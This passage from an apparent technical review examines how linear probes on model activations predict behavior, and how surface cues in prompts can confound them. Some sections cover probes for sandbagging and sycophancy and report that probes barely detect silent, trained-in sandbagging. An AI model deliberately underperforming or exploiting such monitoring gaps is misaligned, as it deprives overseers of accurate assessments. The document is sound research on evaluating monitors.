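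Researchers can also test probes on unaltered, harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of such requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports 29% to 42% for its probes, though they clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. All of these probes predict a property of the request, so the results are evidence about what probes tend to learn, not about whether a model has decided anything.

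*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* applies the idea to a model's own behavior, using probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, such as giving a wrong answer to a problem the model can solve in order to appear less capable. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. The text often revealed the behavior, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) or in the chain of thought. When the researchers filtered out those tokens, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

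Whether such a drop supports the view depends on whether the removed text caused the behavior. If a model sandbags because its system prompt instructs it to underperform, deleting that instruction before the model processes the conversation also removes the cause of the sandbagging, so a probe that no longer detects it may be right. A fairer test leaves the instruction in place and withholds only the activations at its tokens from the probe. Attention carries information from the instruction to later tokens, so if the model is about to underperform, the activations there should show some trace of it. A large drop in this test would be good evidence that the probe had relied on the words of the instruction.

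The effect of removing a chain of thought is harder to interpret, because Mendi and Bent's results suggest that a model can make its decision while writing the chain. Deleting the reasoning would then remove both the words that reveal the decision and the steps that produced it. But those words can be enough for a good prediction without activations. In *PRISM* (2026), a classifier that only counted words identified sentences showing awareness of a test with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for a published probe.

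*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* partly avoids these difficulties with a second experiment, in which the researchers trained models to show a behavior without putting it into words. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. The sandbagging probes did hardly better than guessing. Unstated behavior is probably the more important case for safety monitoring, since a model that sandbags on its own initiative may not announce it.

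However, the comparison changes the model as well as the text. Training may produce sandbagging through a different computation than an instruction does, and a linear probe detects only the direction it has learned. The low score is strong evidence that these probes can't be trusted to catch silent sandbagging, but a probe trained on examples of silent sandbagging might find a signal they missed.

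## The view that the difference lies in what can be read easily

The third interpretation starts from the fact that a strong enough predictor reading only the prompt would always match the probe, even though Seo and colleagues' small encoder did not. The activations before a model's first word contain no information that the prompt lacks, so a perfect predictor would do equally well with either. But real predictors are limited. If a simple classifier can extract the answer from the activations but not from the prompt, the model has already done some of the computation needed to get from the prompt to the answer, and on this view a probe measures that computation.

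### Why no probe can beat a perfect reader of the prompt

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. This quantity builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between an answer *A* and a prompt *X* is the average drop in entropy for someone who learns the prompt:

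I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

(An H followed by parentheses stands for entropy. An H on its own will stand for the activations.)

Pimentel and colleagues wanted to predict linguistic properties such as part of speech, but their argument carries over to a model's own answer. With the weights fixed, the activations at the last token of the prompt are a function of the prompt. Someone who has the full prompt therefore learns nothing more about the answer from the activations, so I(A; H | X) = 0. Sampling doesn't change this, because the software draws the first token only after the model has computed these activations. The information that prompt and activations jointly provide is the same whichever comes first:

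I(A; X) + I(A; H | X) = I(A; H) + I(A; X | H)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term can't be negative, so

I(A; H) ≤ I(A; X)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can lose information but never add any.

The activations probably lose no information from the prompt either. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for the standard design of text-generating models. After random initialization and ordinary training, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof doesn't cover models whose numbers are rounded to save memory. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same vector. When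 every prompt has its own vector, I(A; X | H) is also zero, so the prompt and the activations are equally informative.

Someone with a copy of the model can predict its answer from the prompt alone. Running the copy many times on the same prompt gives the probability of each answer, and no probe can predict better than that.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representations. Their argument also weakens one kind of evidence for the view that probes mostly read the question. A strong enough prompt-only predictor must match the probe whether or not the model has decided anything, so a near tie between the probe and a strong predictor, such as Ashuach and colleagues' large embedding model, can't show that the model hasn't made a decision.

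Real predictors are far from perfect, as experiments in the same paper show. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimated amount of information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages and slightly lower in the other six. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data and call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

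### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a definition that same year. One of its examples is coded messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decipher them, but they are useless to anyone who can't decipher them. Deciphering them adds no mutual information, but it makes the plans much easier to predict.

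To capture this, they first fix a class *V* of permitted predictors, for example all logistic regressions. Each predictor gives a probability for every possible answer. If it gave probability *p* to the answer that actually occurs, its log loss is −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident mistake costs a lot. H_V(A | H) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the class can achieve with the activations, and H_V(A) is the lowest it can achieve without them. The usable information is the difference:

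I_V(H → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | H)

The class must include predictors that ignore their input, so that extra input can never make prediction worse. If the class contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only certain linear predictors of a number, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. For restricted classes, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea for training data. One of its examples is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength using only the rules of its games and a learning algorithm.

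*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes that usable information is a lower bound on mutual information. A linear probe's success therefore shows that the activations contain at least as much information about the answer as the probe extracts, but if the probe fails, they may still contain the answer in a form it can't extract.

To find out what activations add to something already known, we need a conditional version. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply one. If *F* stands for the prompt's surface features, it is

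I_V(H → A | F) = H_V(A | F) − H_V(A | F, H)

In practice, a researcher trains one probe on the surface features alone and another on the surface features and activations together, then compares their losses on new examples. Seo and colleagues' subtraction, by contrast, lowers the activations' score when they lack information that the question already supplies.

The difference can be large. In the made-up case of the 200 prompts, knowing whether the word is present lowers the uncertainty about the answer from 1 bit to 0.47. Suppose one activation is +1 on the ten yes prompts without the word, −1 on the ten no prompts with it, and 0 on the other 180. Alone, the activation lowers the uncertainty only to 0.90 bits, so subtraction makes it look 0.43 bits worse than the word. But a logistic probe given both the word and the activation can predict all 200 answers, so the activation's conditional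 gain is 0.47 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in ELMo, an older language model with a layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that add context. Measured by subtraction, the first context layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second had 0.16 bits more. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The second layer had looked worse partly because it had lost some of the information in the word vectors.

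### The exclusive-or example

Suppose a prompt contains two random bits, and a model answers yes if exactly one of them is 1, a function called exclusive-or. The prompt completely determines the answer, so the activations can't add any information in the ordinary sense.

A logistic regression that has only the two bits multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and turns the resulting score into a probability of yes. One possible score is 2(*b*₁ + *b*₂) − 1, where a positive score predicts yes:

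| Bits | Model's answer | Score | Prediction | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | −1 | no | 0.45 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1 | yes | 0.45 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 1 | yes | 0.45 |
| 1, 1 | no | 3 | yes | 4.40 |

The predictions are right in three of the four cases, an accuracy of 75%, but the average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from always giving yes a probability of 50%. No choice of weights can bring the loss below 1 bit, because the scores of the two yes cases always add up to the same total as the scores of the two no cases, so the regression can't score the yes cases higher on average. The AUROC is also 0.5 for any choice of weights. The two bits therefore give this class of predictors no usable information.

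Now suppose one of the model's activations is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no. A logistic regression with a large weight on that activation can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. The activations add 1 bit of usable information to the full prompt, but 0 bits of ordinary information. The two amounts differ because the model has computed something that a linear predictor could not.

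Something similar happens in Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. The moves determine the board, so a perfect predictor given only the moves would always be right. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a predictor that used which player had placed each disc but ignored flips. It was right about 80% of the time on whether a square was black, white or empty, compared with 74% for a published linear probe. When the labels were instead "belongs to the player about to move", "belongs to the opponent" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99%, compared with 81% for the predictor that ignored flips. The model had evidently worked out the flips. But to get a disc's colour, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and that combination is an exclusive-or.

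Linear probes can sometimes extract the exclusive-or of two features from a large language model even when it has no obvious use. One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* is that this may be a by-product of the model representing one feature slightly differently when the other is present, which is enough for a probe. (Another participant, using a different model, got at most 75% accuracy, which a probe can reach by checking whether either feature is present.) In the made-up example, the exclusive-or is not a by-product, because the model gives it as its answer. In general, though, a gain in usable information can come from a computation that plays no part in the model's behavior.

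### Counting the effort

Usable information depends on the best predictor in a class, but not on how many examples it takes to find that predictor. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also takes the number of examples into account. In its setup, Alice has a model's activations and the matching labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

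In one of their two methods, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression, which costs one bit for each yes or no. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next, larger block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ examples in the first block, the total length is

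*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block of labels | activations)

where each probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. If a probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, that answer costs only 0.15 bits. So the total is short when the probe learns quickly, and a probe that needs most of the data before it becomes accurate gets little credit for its final accuracy.

Voita and Titov tested this on part-of-speech tags and on a control task that gave each word a fixed, randomly chosen tag. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The probe could memorize the random tags, but it needed much more data to do so.

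Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed few questions to train their correctness probe. This is informal evidence of the same kind, since it suggests that the activations separate right and wrong answers in a simple way. It would be more informative about the model if compared with the number of questions a text-only predictor needs.

### Four ways to measure the model's contribution

The conditional information I(A; H | X) is zero because the reader is unlimited and has the whole prompt, the model is fixed, and the activations come before any sampled token. Dropping each of these conditions gives "the model's own contribution" a different meaning.

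The result in the exclusive-or example comes from limiting the reader. With such a limit, the activations can add usable information even when the reader has the complete prompt, because the model has put that information into a form that is easier to read.

When a researcher describes the prompt only by coarse features, such as its length and topic, activations can improve the prediction even for a reader with unlimited computing power. But if the activations preserve the whole prompt, this gain, I(A; H | F), equals I(A; X | F), which is what the rest of the prompt adds to those features. The gain may therefore come from an informative word that the researcher left out. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a few surface features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.515 after 48 tokens of an answer, and adding the activations raised it by 0.243. A classifier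 that used the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641, and the activations beat it by only 0.118. A language model fine-tuned to read the text did better than that classifier, and the author concludes that across questions the activations do not beat every reader of the text.

A large gain from activations can therefore result from a poor baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compares activations with signals from a model's output. In that comparison, removing some of the output signals from the baseline could increase the gain from activations even as the combined predictor got worse. The paper recommends reporting the baseline, the probe, the combination and the gain together.

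A gain also depends on how much improvement is possible. Garg calls the best possible score with the coarse features the floor and the best possible score with the full input the ceiling, and divides the gain by the distance between them. In one test, small models estimated an overall effect from simulated studies. When the data became noisier, the gain in R² from their activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the distance from floor to ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations still supplied about 95% of the possible gain, so the drop doesn't show that the models got worse at the task. Randomness in sampling also lowers the ceiling for behavior prediction.

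Varying the model makes the prompt insufficient in a different way. If one model says yes to a prompt and another says no, a predictor can't determine the answer from the prompt alone, but it can from the activations. This case comes closest to what Seo and colleagues mean by model-side information. Some of the gain may still be trivial, because a probe could learn to recognize a model that nearly always says yes. Cross-model probes, which use another model's activations on the same prompt, give a more careful comparison.

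Varying the sampled tokens means comparing several answers to one prompt. If a model says yes half the time, the prompt leaves one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Once the model has written some of its reasoning, the activations also depend on the tokens drawn so far, so they can supply part of that bit, which even an unlimited reader of the prompt alone could not. But the activations are still a function of the prompt and the text so far, so an unlimited reader of both could predict the answer equally well. Mendi and Bent's probe, for example, became accurate only at the end of the reasoning, when the model may already have written its choice.

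### Does the answer depend on who reads?

The obvious objection is that researchers can change the result by choosing a different class of predictors. In the exclusive-or example, if the logistic regression also receives the product of the two bits as an input, it can compute *b*₁ + *b*₂ − 2*b*₁*b*₂, which is the exclusive-or, and the activations add nothing. Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. They argue that if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain, the best probe is the most accurate one, and they see no difference between a probe that finds the structure in the activations and one that learns the task.

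Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong measure. A code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but hardly anyone would call the two equally useful. BERT makes these properties easier to extract, and usable information measures that difference. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) similarly argues that activations hold no information about decisions beyond what is in the input, and that the question is how the model organizes this information and whether it uses it.

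Once the class of predictors is fixed, the measure is not arbitrary, because whether a linear predictor can extract an answer from certain activations is a fact about those activations. This doesn't settle which class to fix, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct one. The choice is easy for a practical monitor, since the relevant class is whatever predictors the monitor can run, but it is harder for claims about the model itself.

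Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, suggest giving a probe the same form as the model component that would use the information. This justifies linear probes at the final layer, where the model applies a linear map to score the next token. It justifies them less well at earlier layers, whose output goes to attention and feed-forward modules that can do more than a linear map. Pimentel and colleagues built a probe in the form of an attention head and tested how much of a sentence's grammatical structure it could recover from BERT. It recovered 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits, while a more restricted probe recovered only 23. But none of BERT's actual attention heads produced weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure, so even a well-chosen probe shows only what a component could extract.

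*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes the same point with two systems that each have one bit of usable information about a yes-or-no outcome, although one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. The measure depends on the best predictor in the class, so it doesn't reflect how well each system uses its information.

The "work" in Hewitt and colleagues' reply also includes more than making a decision. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. On a second set of part-of-speech data, sending the labels took 462 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 294 with the first random layer and 192 with the first trained layer. Much of the saving therefore came from mixing in neighboring words, which even an untrained network does. A trained model does far more, but some of that work only identifies the topic or the type of question,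 which a sentence encoder also does. If a probe beats a word count because the activations make the topic easy to extract, the gain is usable information, but it is information about the question.

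## Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

A high probe score may only reflect the probe's capacity to memorize. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this risk by training the same probe on meaningless labels.

### Random tags for words

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word in a text one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence. If "run" gets the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in every sentence, and "walk" may count as a preposition. They drew each tag about as often as it occurs in the real task, so guessing works about equally well in both tasks.

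These tags are unrelated to English grammar, so a probe can't work out one word's tag from the tags of other words. It has to identify the word from the activations and give the tag that word had in training. Its highest expected score is the share of test words that also occurred in the training text, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang report these scores for the first context layer of ELMo, in percent:

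| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

For the linear probe, the difference is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. A probe that can store an arbitrary tag for nearly every word could also have stored each word's usual tag, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removes much of this capacity but barely lowers accuracy on the real tags.

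The larger probe's extra capacity also seems to cause a distinct kind of mistake. The probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for plurals and for names in a way that the linear probe could not.

The control score indicates only how accurate a probe could be by memorizing, so selectivity doesn't measure how much the probe did memorize. The linear probe reached 71.2% on the random tags but may have memorized very little on the real task.

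### Why a prompt is not like a word

The method works because the same words appear in both the training and test data. In behavior prediction, each prompt usually occurs once and has one label. If a researcher randomly labels every prompt yes or no and tests the probe on new prompts, its expected accuracy can't exceed chance. With balanced labels, that is about 50%, whether the probe has one weight or a million. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus a constant, so a probe of either size that is 92% accurate on the real labels has a selectivity of about 42 points.

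*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to distinguish three states of the evidence available for a question, and then trained them again with shuffled labels. The models had from 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled ones. The paper correctly infers that the probes depend on meaningful labels. But no probe trained on shuffled labels can be expected to beat one third on unseen examples, so the comparison can't identify a probe that memorizes easily.

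The control can fail to measure memorization even when the same units occur in both the training and test sets. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) assigns random labels by word for its tagging probes. But for probes that predict the statistics of short word sequences, it draws the random targets separately for the training and test sets. A sequence that occurs in both sets then has two unrelated targets, so memorizing its training target doesn't help the probe on the test set.

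A behavior probe that has memorized individual prompts will do poorly on new ones. A more worrying possibility is that the probe memorizes one answer for each topic, template or source of questions. An ordinary split into training and test prompts won't reveal this, because the same topics, templates and sources appear in both sets.

### Shuffled labels

The simplest adaptation is a permutation test. The researcher trains and scores the probe on the real labels, shuffles the labels among the prompts, trains and scores it again, and repeats this many times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries about neural networks, gives the usual formula:

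*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The number of shuffles limits how small *p* can be. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

A small *p* makes it unlikely that the probe's score is a lucky result of having few examples. It can also account for luck in choosing a layer or a setting, if the researcher repeats the choice after every shuffle. Otherwise, the score on the real labels is the best of several attempts, while the score on each set of shuffled labels comes from only one. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), in one of its tests, repeats the whole selection of the probe's settings in each of 1,000 permutations.

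Researchers also have to decide which labels to shuffle. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels and tests on the real ones. The probe should still score near chance on average, but a single shuffle is not enough to check this. If one feature dominates the activations, a probe trained on shuffled labels may happen to weight it in the right direction and score very well, or in the wrong direction and score very badly.

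### Random labels by topic or template

A closer equivalent of the control task gives each topic, rather than each prompt, a random label. Suppose a data set has 40 topics with 50 prompts each. The researcher assigns yes to 20 topics at random and no to the rest, trains the probe on 40 prompts from each topic and tests it on the other 10. To score well, the probe has to identify each prompt's topic and output the label assigned to it. A score of 95% would mean that the probe can easily store one answer per topic. The same procedure works for templates, such as "What field did ... work in?"

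Low selectivity on this control doesn't discredit the probe, because the control may be the easier task. The topic fully determines the random labels but usually not the model's behavior. The researcher can instead estimate how much of the real score the topics could account for by shuffling the real labels within each topic. Each topic keeps its true share of yes answers, and a probe can do no better than learn those shares.

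*Same Evidence, Different Target* uses a variant for probes that classify how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. Each permutation swaps the four labels differently in each scenario. The labels stay consistent within a scenario but no longer mean the same thing across scenarios, so the test shows whether the probe's score depends on that shared meaning.

### Position in a chain of thought

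*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) applied both kinds of control to positions in a model's reasoning. The same positions recur across the data because nearly every chain has a tenth token and a fiftieth, whereas each question appears only once.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to film recommendations. Each model received every question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. The researchers then replaced the activations at the last token of the direct prompt with those from each token of the reasoning in turn, a technique called activation patching. They labeled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of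 the activation vectors were recovering for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

A linear probe then predicted this label from a single vector, for questions it had not been trained on. But vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do better than chance just by estimating how far along the chain a vector was.

One control gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. This keeps each position's exact success rate but randomizes which questions the successes belong to.

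| Average over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, random labels by position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, shuffle within positions | 0.284 | 0.263 |

A probe that used only each position's success rate would score just three to five points above guessing, so these rates explain little of the real probes' scores. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes. It was lowest, at 0.042, for Qwen on causal judgment questions, where the probe scored only 0.524.

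These results are strong evidence that the probes don't merely track position. As Mehrafarin and Konstas say, within-position selectivity measures whether a probe separates recovering from failed vectors at the same position, but those vectors come from different questions. Suppose questions with a certain phrase are easy and most of their vectors recover the answer. A probe that detects the phrase would separate the two classes at every position and have high selectivity, without any information about which reasoning steps are useful. Comparing only vectors from the same chain would rule this out.

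The probes also worked to some extent on tasks they were not trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, compared with 0.518 and 0.507 for the within-position control probes. This suggests that they detect something not entirely specific to the wording of one task. But the label describes what a vector does when researchers move it into another run, so these results are only indirect evidence of whether a probe can read the model's own upcoming answer.

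A related design assigns each sequence's whole run of labels to another sequence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks that process strings of brackets. A probe can reach about 24% accuracy on that task using position alone. The control probes scored 24%, while the real probes scored 100%.

### Untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the labels but replaces the model with a copy that has random weights. The researcher runs the same prompts through the copy and trains the same probe on its activations. If the probe does equally well, the model's training contributed nothing to the score.

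*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without the proper statistical correction found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports something similar for probes that use BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

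Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found features in three untrained models that scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. It gives a similar explanation, that words with similar initial vectors still have similar vectors after passing through random weights.

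Probes can do some tasks only if the language model has been trained. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four types of probe distinguished true from false statements about animals with an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers randomized the model's weights. Presumably this is because a statement's truth depends on how its words fit together, whereas individual words often reveal a review's sentiment.

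The two baselines can complement each other. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained word vectors into an untrained network. A linear probe on that network reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, close to the 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second context layer. But selectivity was only 20.6 points for the untrained network, compared with 31.4 for ELMo's layer. They conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on identifying the word, which is harder to do from ELMo's second layer.

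An untrained network has no sensible behavior to predict, so a researcher using one as a baseline has to keep the trained model's answers as labels and take only the activations from the untrained copy. The baseline probe then predicts those answers from a crude encoding of the prompt, produced by a network that has learned nothing about topics or facts. If a probe on the trained model's activations does better, the trained weights matter, but the model uses those weights both to recognize a history question and to decide how to answer it.

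### When the two baselines disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks and untrained networks gave opposite results. Instead of attaching a classifier to GPT-2, they trained a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the input, that makes GPT-2 itself output the part-of-speech tag as its next token. They hoped this method would extract what GPT-2 had already learned while learning little on its own.

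| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

On the untrained network, the prefix was barely more accurate than always choosing the most common tag, which is right 12.58% of the time. By that measure, it learns the least on its own of the three methods. But it also had the highest accuracy on random tags, so it is the worst of the three by selectivity.

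Li and colleagues argue that the control task is flawed because it rests on the assumption that activations can't help with random labels, which would mean the control score reflects only the probe. When they ran the control task on the untrained GPT-2, accuracy fell to 7.66% for the prefix, 45.71% for the probe with hidden layers and 35.76% for the linear probe, so the control score also depends on the activations.

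The objection is right that Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task is too strong. But their comparison of ELMo's layers doesn't need that claim, because they attribute the difference in selectivity to how easily a probe can identify words at each layer. On this reading, a control score measures how easily a particular probe can memorize from particular activations. This is still the relevant risk, since the probe uses the same activations for the real task. However, a difference in selectivity between two models may then come from the models and not from the probes.

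The prefix may also be good at memorizing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it has trained parameters and could learn the task by itself. They also mention that prefixes may act like small trainable modules inside the network, and that the noise in a randomly initialized model may prevent such modules from learning. If so, the 13.14% shows that the method fails on random networks, not that it is incapable of memorizing. This seems the better explanation, because a method that learns random tags with 74% accuracy clearly can memorize. The authors themselves leave the question open. (Description-length probing offers another check, since it also counts how much data the probe needs.)

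### Selective probes can still read the prompt

High selectivity rules out the kind of memorizing that the control task requires, but the probe may still rely on a surface feature of the prompt. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property in question. But activations also encode the prompt's words, and if one of those words predicts the model's answer, a probe that detects it will have high selectivity too.

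In the made-up case of the 200 prompts, half contain a word whose presence or absence predicts 90% of the model's answers. Suppose the activations consist of a single number, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe trained on these prompts will be 90% accurate on a second set of 200 with the same proportions.

If the researcher shuffles all the labels within each set, the probe gets about 50%, so its selectivity is about 40 points. None of 100 shuffles will come near 90%, which gives a *p* of about 0.0099. Now suppose the prompts cover 20 topics, each with five prompts that contain the word and five that don't. The researcher labels every prompt in ten topics yes and every prompt in the other ten no. The single number contains no information about the topic, so the probe again gets 50%, for a selectivity of 40 points. The probe passes both controls without memorizing anything,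 yet a text search for the word would predict the model's answers equally well.

The researcher can expose the problem by instead shuffling the labels separately among the prompts with the word and among those without it. Then 90% of the labels in the first group are still yes and 90% in the second are still no. The control probe also gets 90%, so selectivity falls to zero. But this works only if the researcher already suspects the word.

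*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle for probes that predict word categories. It shuffles labels only among tokens that are similar in frequency, length, capitalization and a few other features, so the control probe can still use those features. Any feature missing from the list can raise the real probe's score above the control probe's.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, rightly cautions that its label shuffles test whether a probe's score depends on the labels but don't rule out other confounding.

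In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct, which is a property of the prompt. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels to check that the original probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure in the activations. Yet when they applied the original probes to two other collections of medical questions, the AUROC fell by 0.12 and 0.21, and they concluded that the signal is partly tied to the structure of the data set. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to a data set's quirks as thoroughly as their link to correctness, so a probe trained on shuffled labels should score close to 0.5 whichever of the two the original probe relies on.

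## Whether the probe beats a predictor that sees only the prompt

Control tasks can't detect that a probe relies on a telltale word in the prompt, because the word does predict the model's behavior. A more direct test is to train a baseline on the text of the prompt, with the same examples and labels as the probe, and compare the two on new prompts. Researchers have used baselines ranging from a rule that ignores the prompt to language models trained to predict the behavior, and a probe that easily beats a weak baseline may only match a stronger one.

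### The most common outcome and the length of the prompt

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common outcome. In Kazei's data, Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of the questions correctly, so predicting failure every time is 70% accurate. A probe has to beat this baseline to show anything, but beating it shows only that the activations contain information that helps prediction, which could be the topic of the question.

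Prompt length is a slightly better baseline. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming problems to a version of Qwen3-4B and ran each program it wrote against the problem's tests. About 40% of the first attempts passed. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test problems. A logistic regression on prompt length in tokens alone scored 0.657.

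Part of the probe's score might still come from prompt length, so Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation vector, Di Cicco fitted a linear regression on the training problems to predict that number from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction from the training and test vectors. A new probe trained on the resulting vectors scored 0.842. Nonlinear effects of length may remain, but they can't explain this score, because more flexible models given only the length, including a random forest and a small neural network, never scored above 0.657.

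This rules out length as the explanation, but few others. The problems come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco didn't test how well the tier or the wording predicts success. A probe that detected only how hard a problem is for people would probably pass the same test, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that this difficulty is easy to extract from activations. Di Cicco also stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have done better by recognizing problems that need long programs.

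### Word counts

A classifier on word counts uses much more of the prompt. It turns each prompt into a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary, usually with a weighting called TF-IDF that favors rare words. In its simplest form, the number is

count in this prompt × log(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word)

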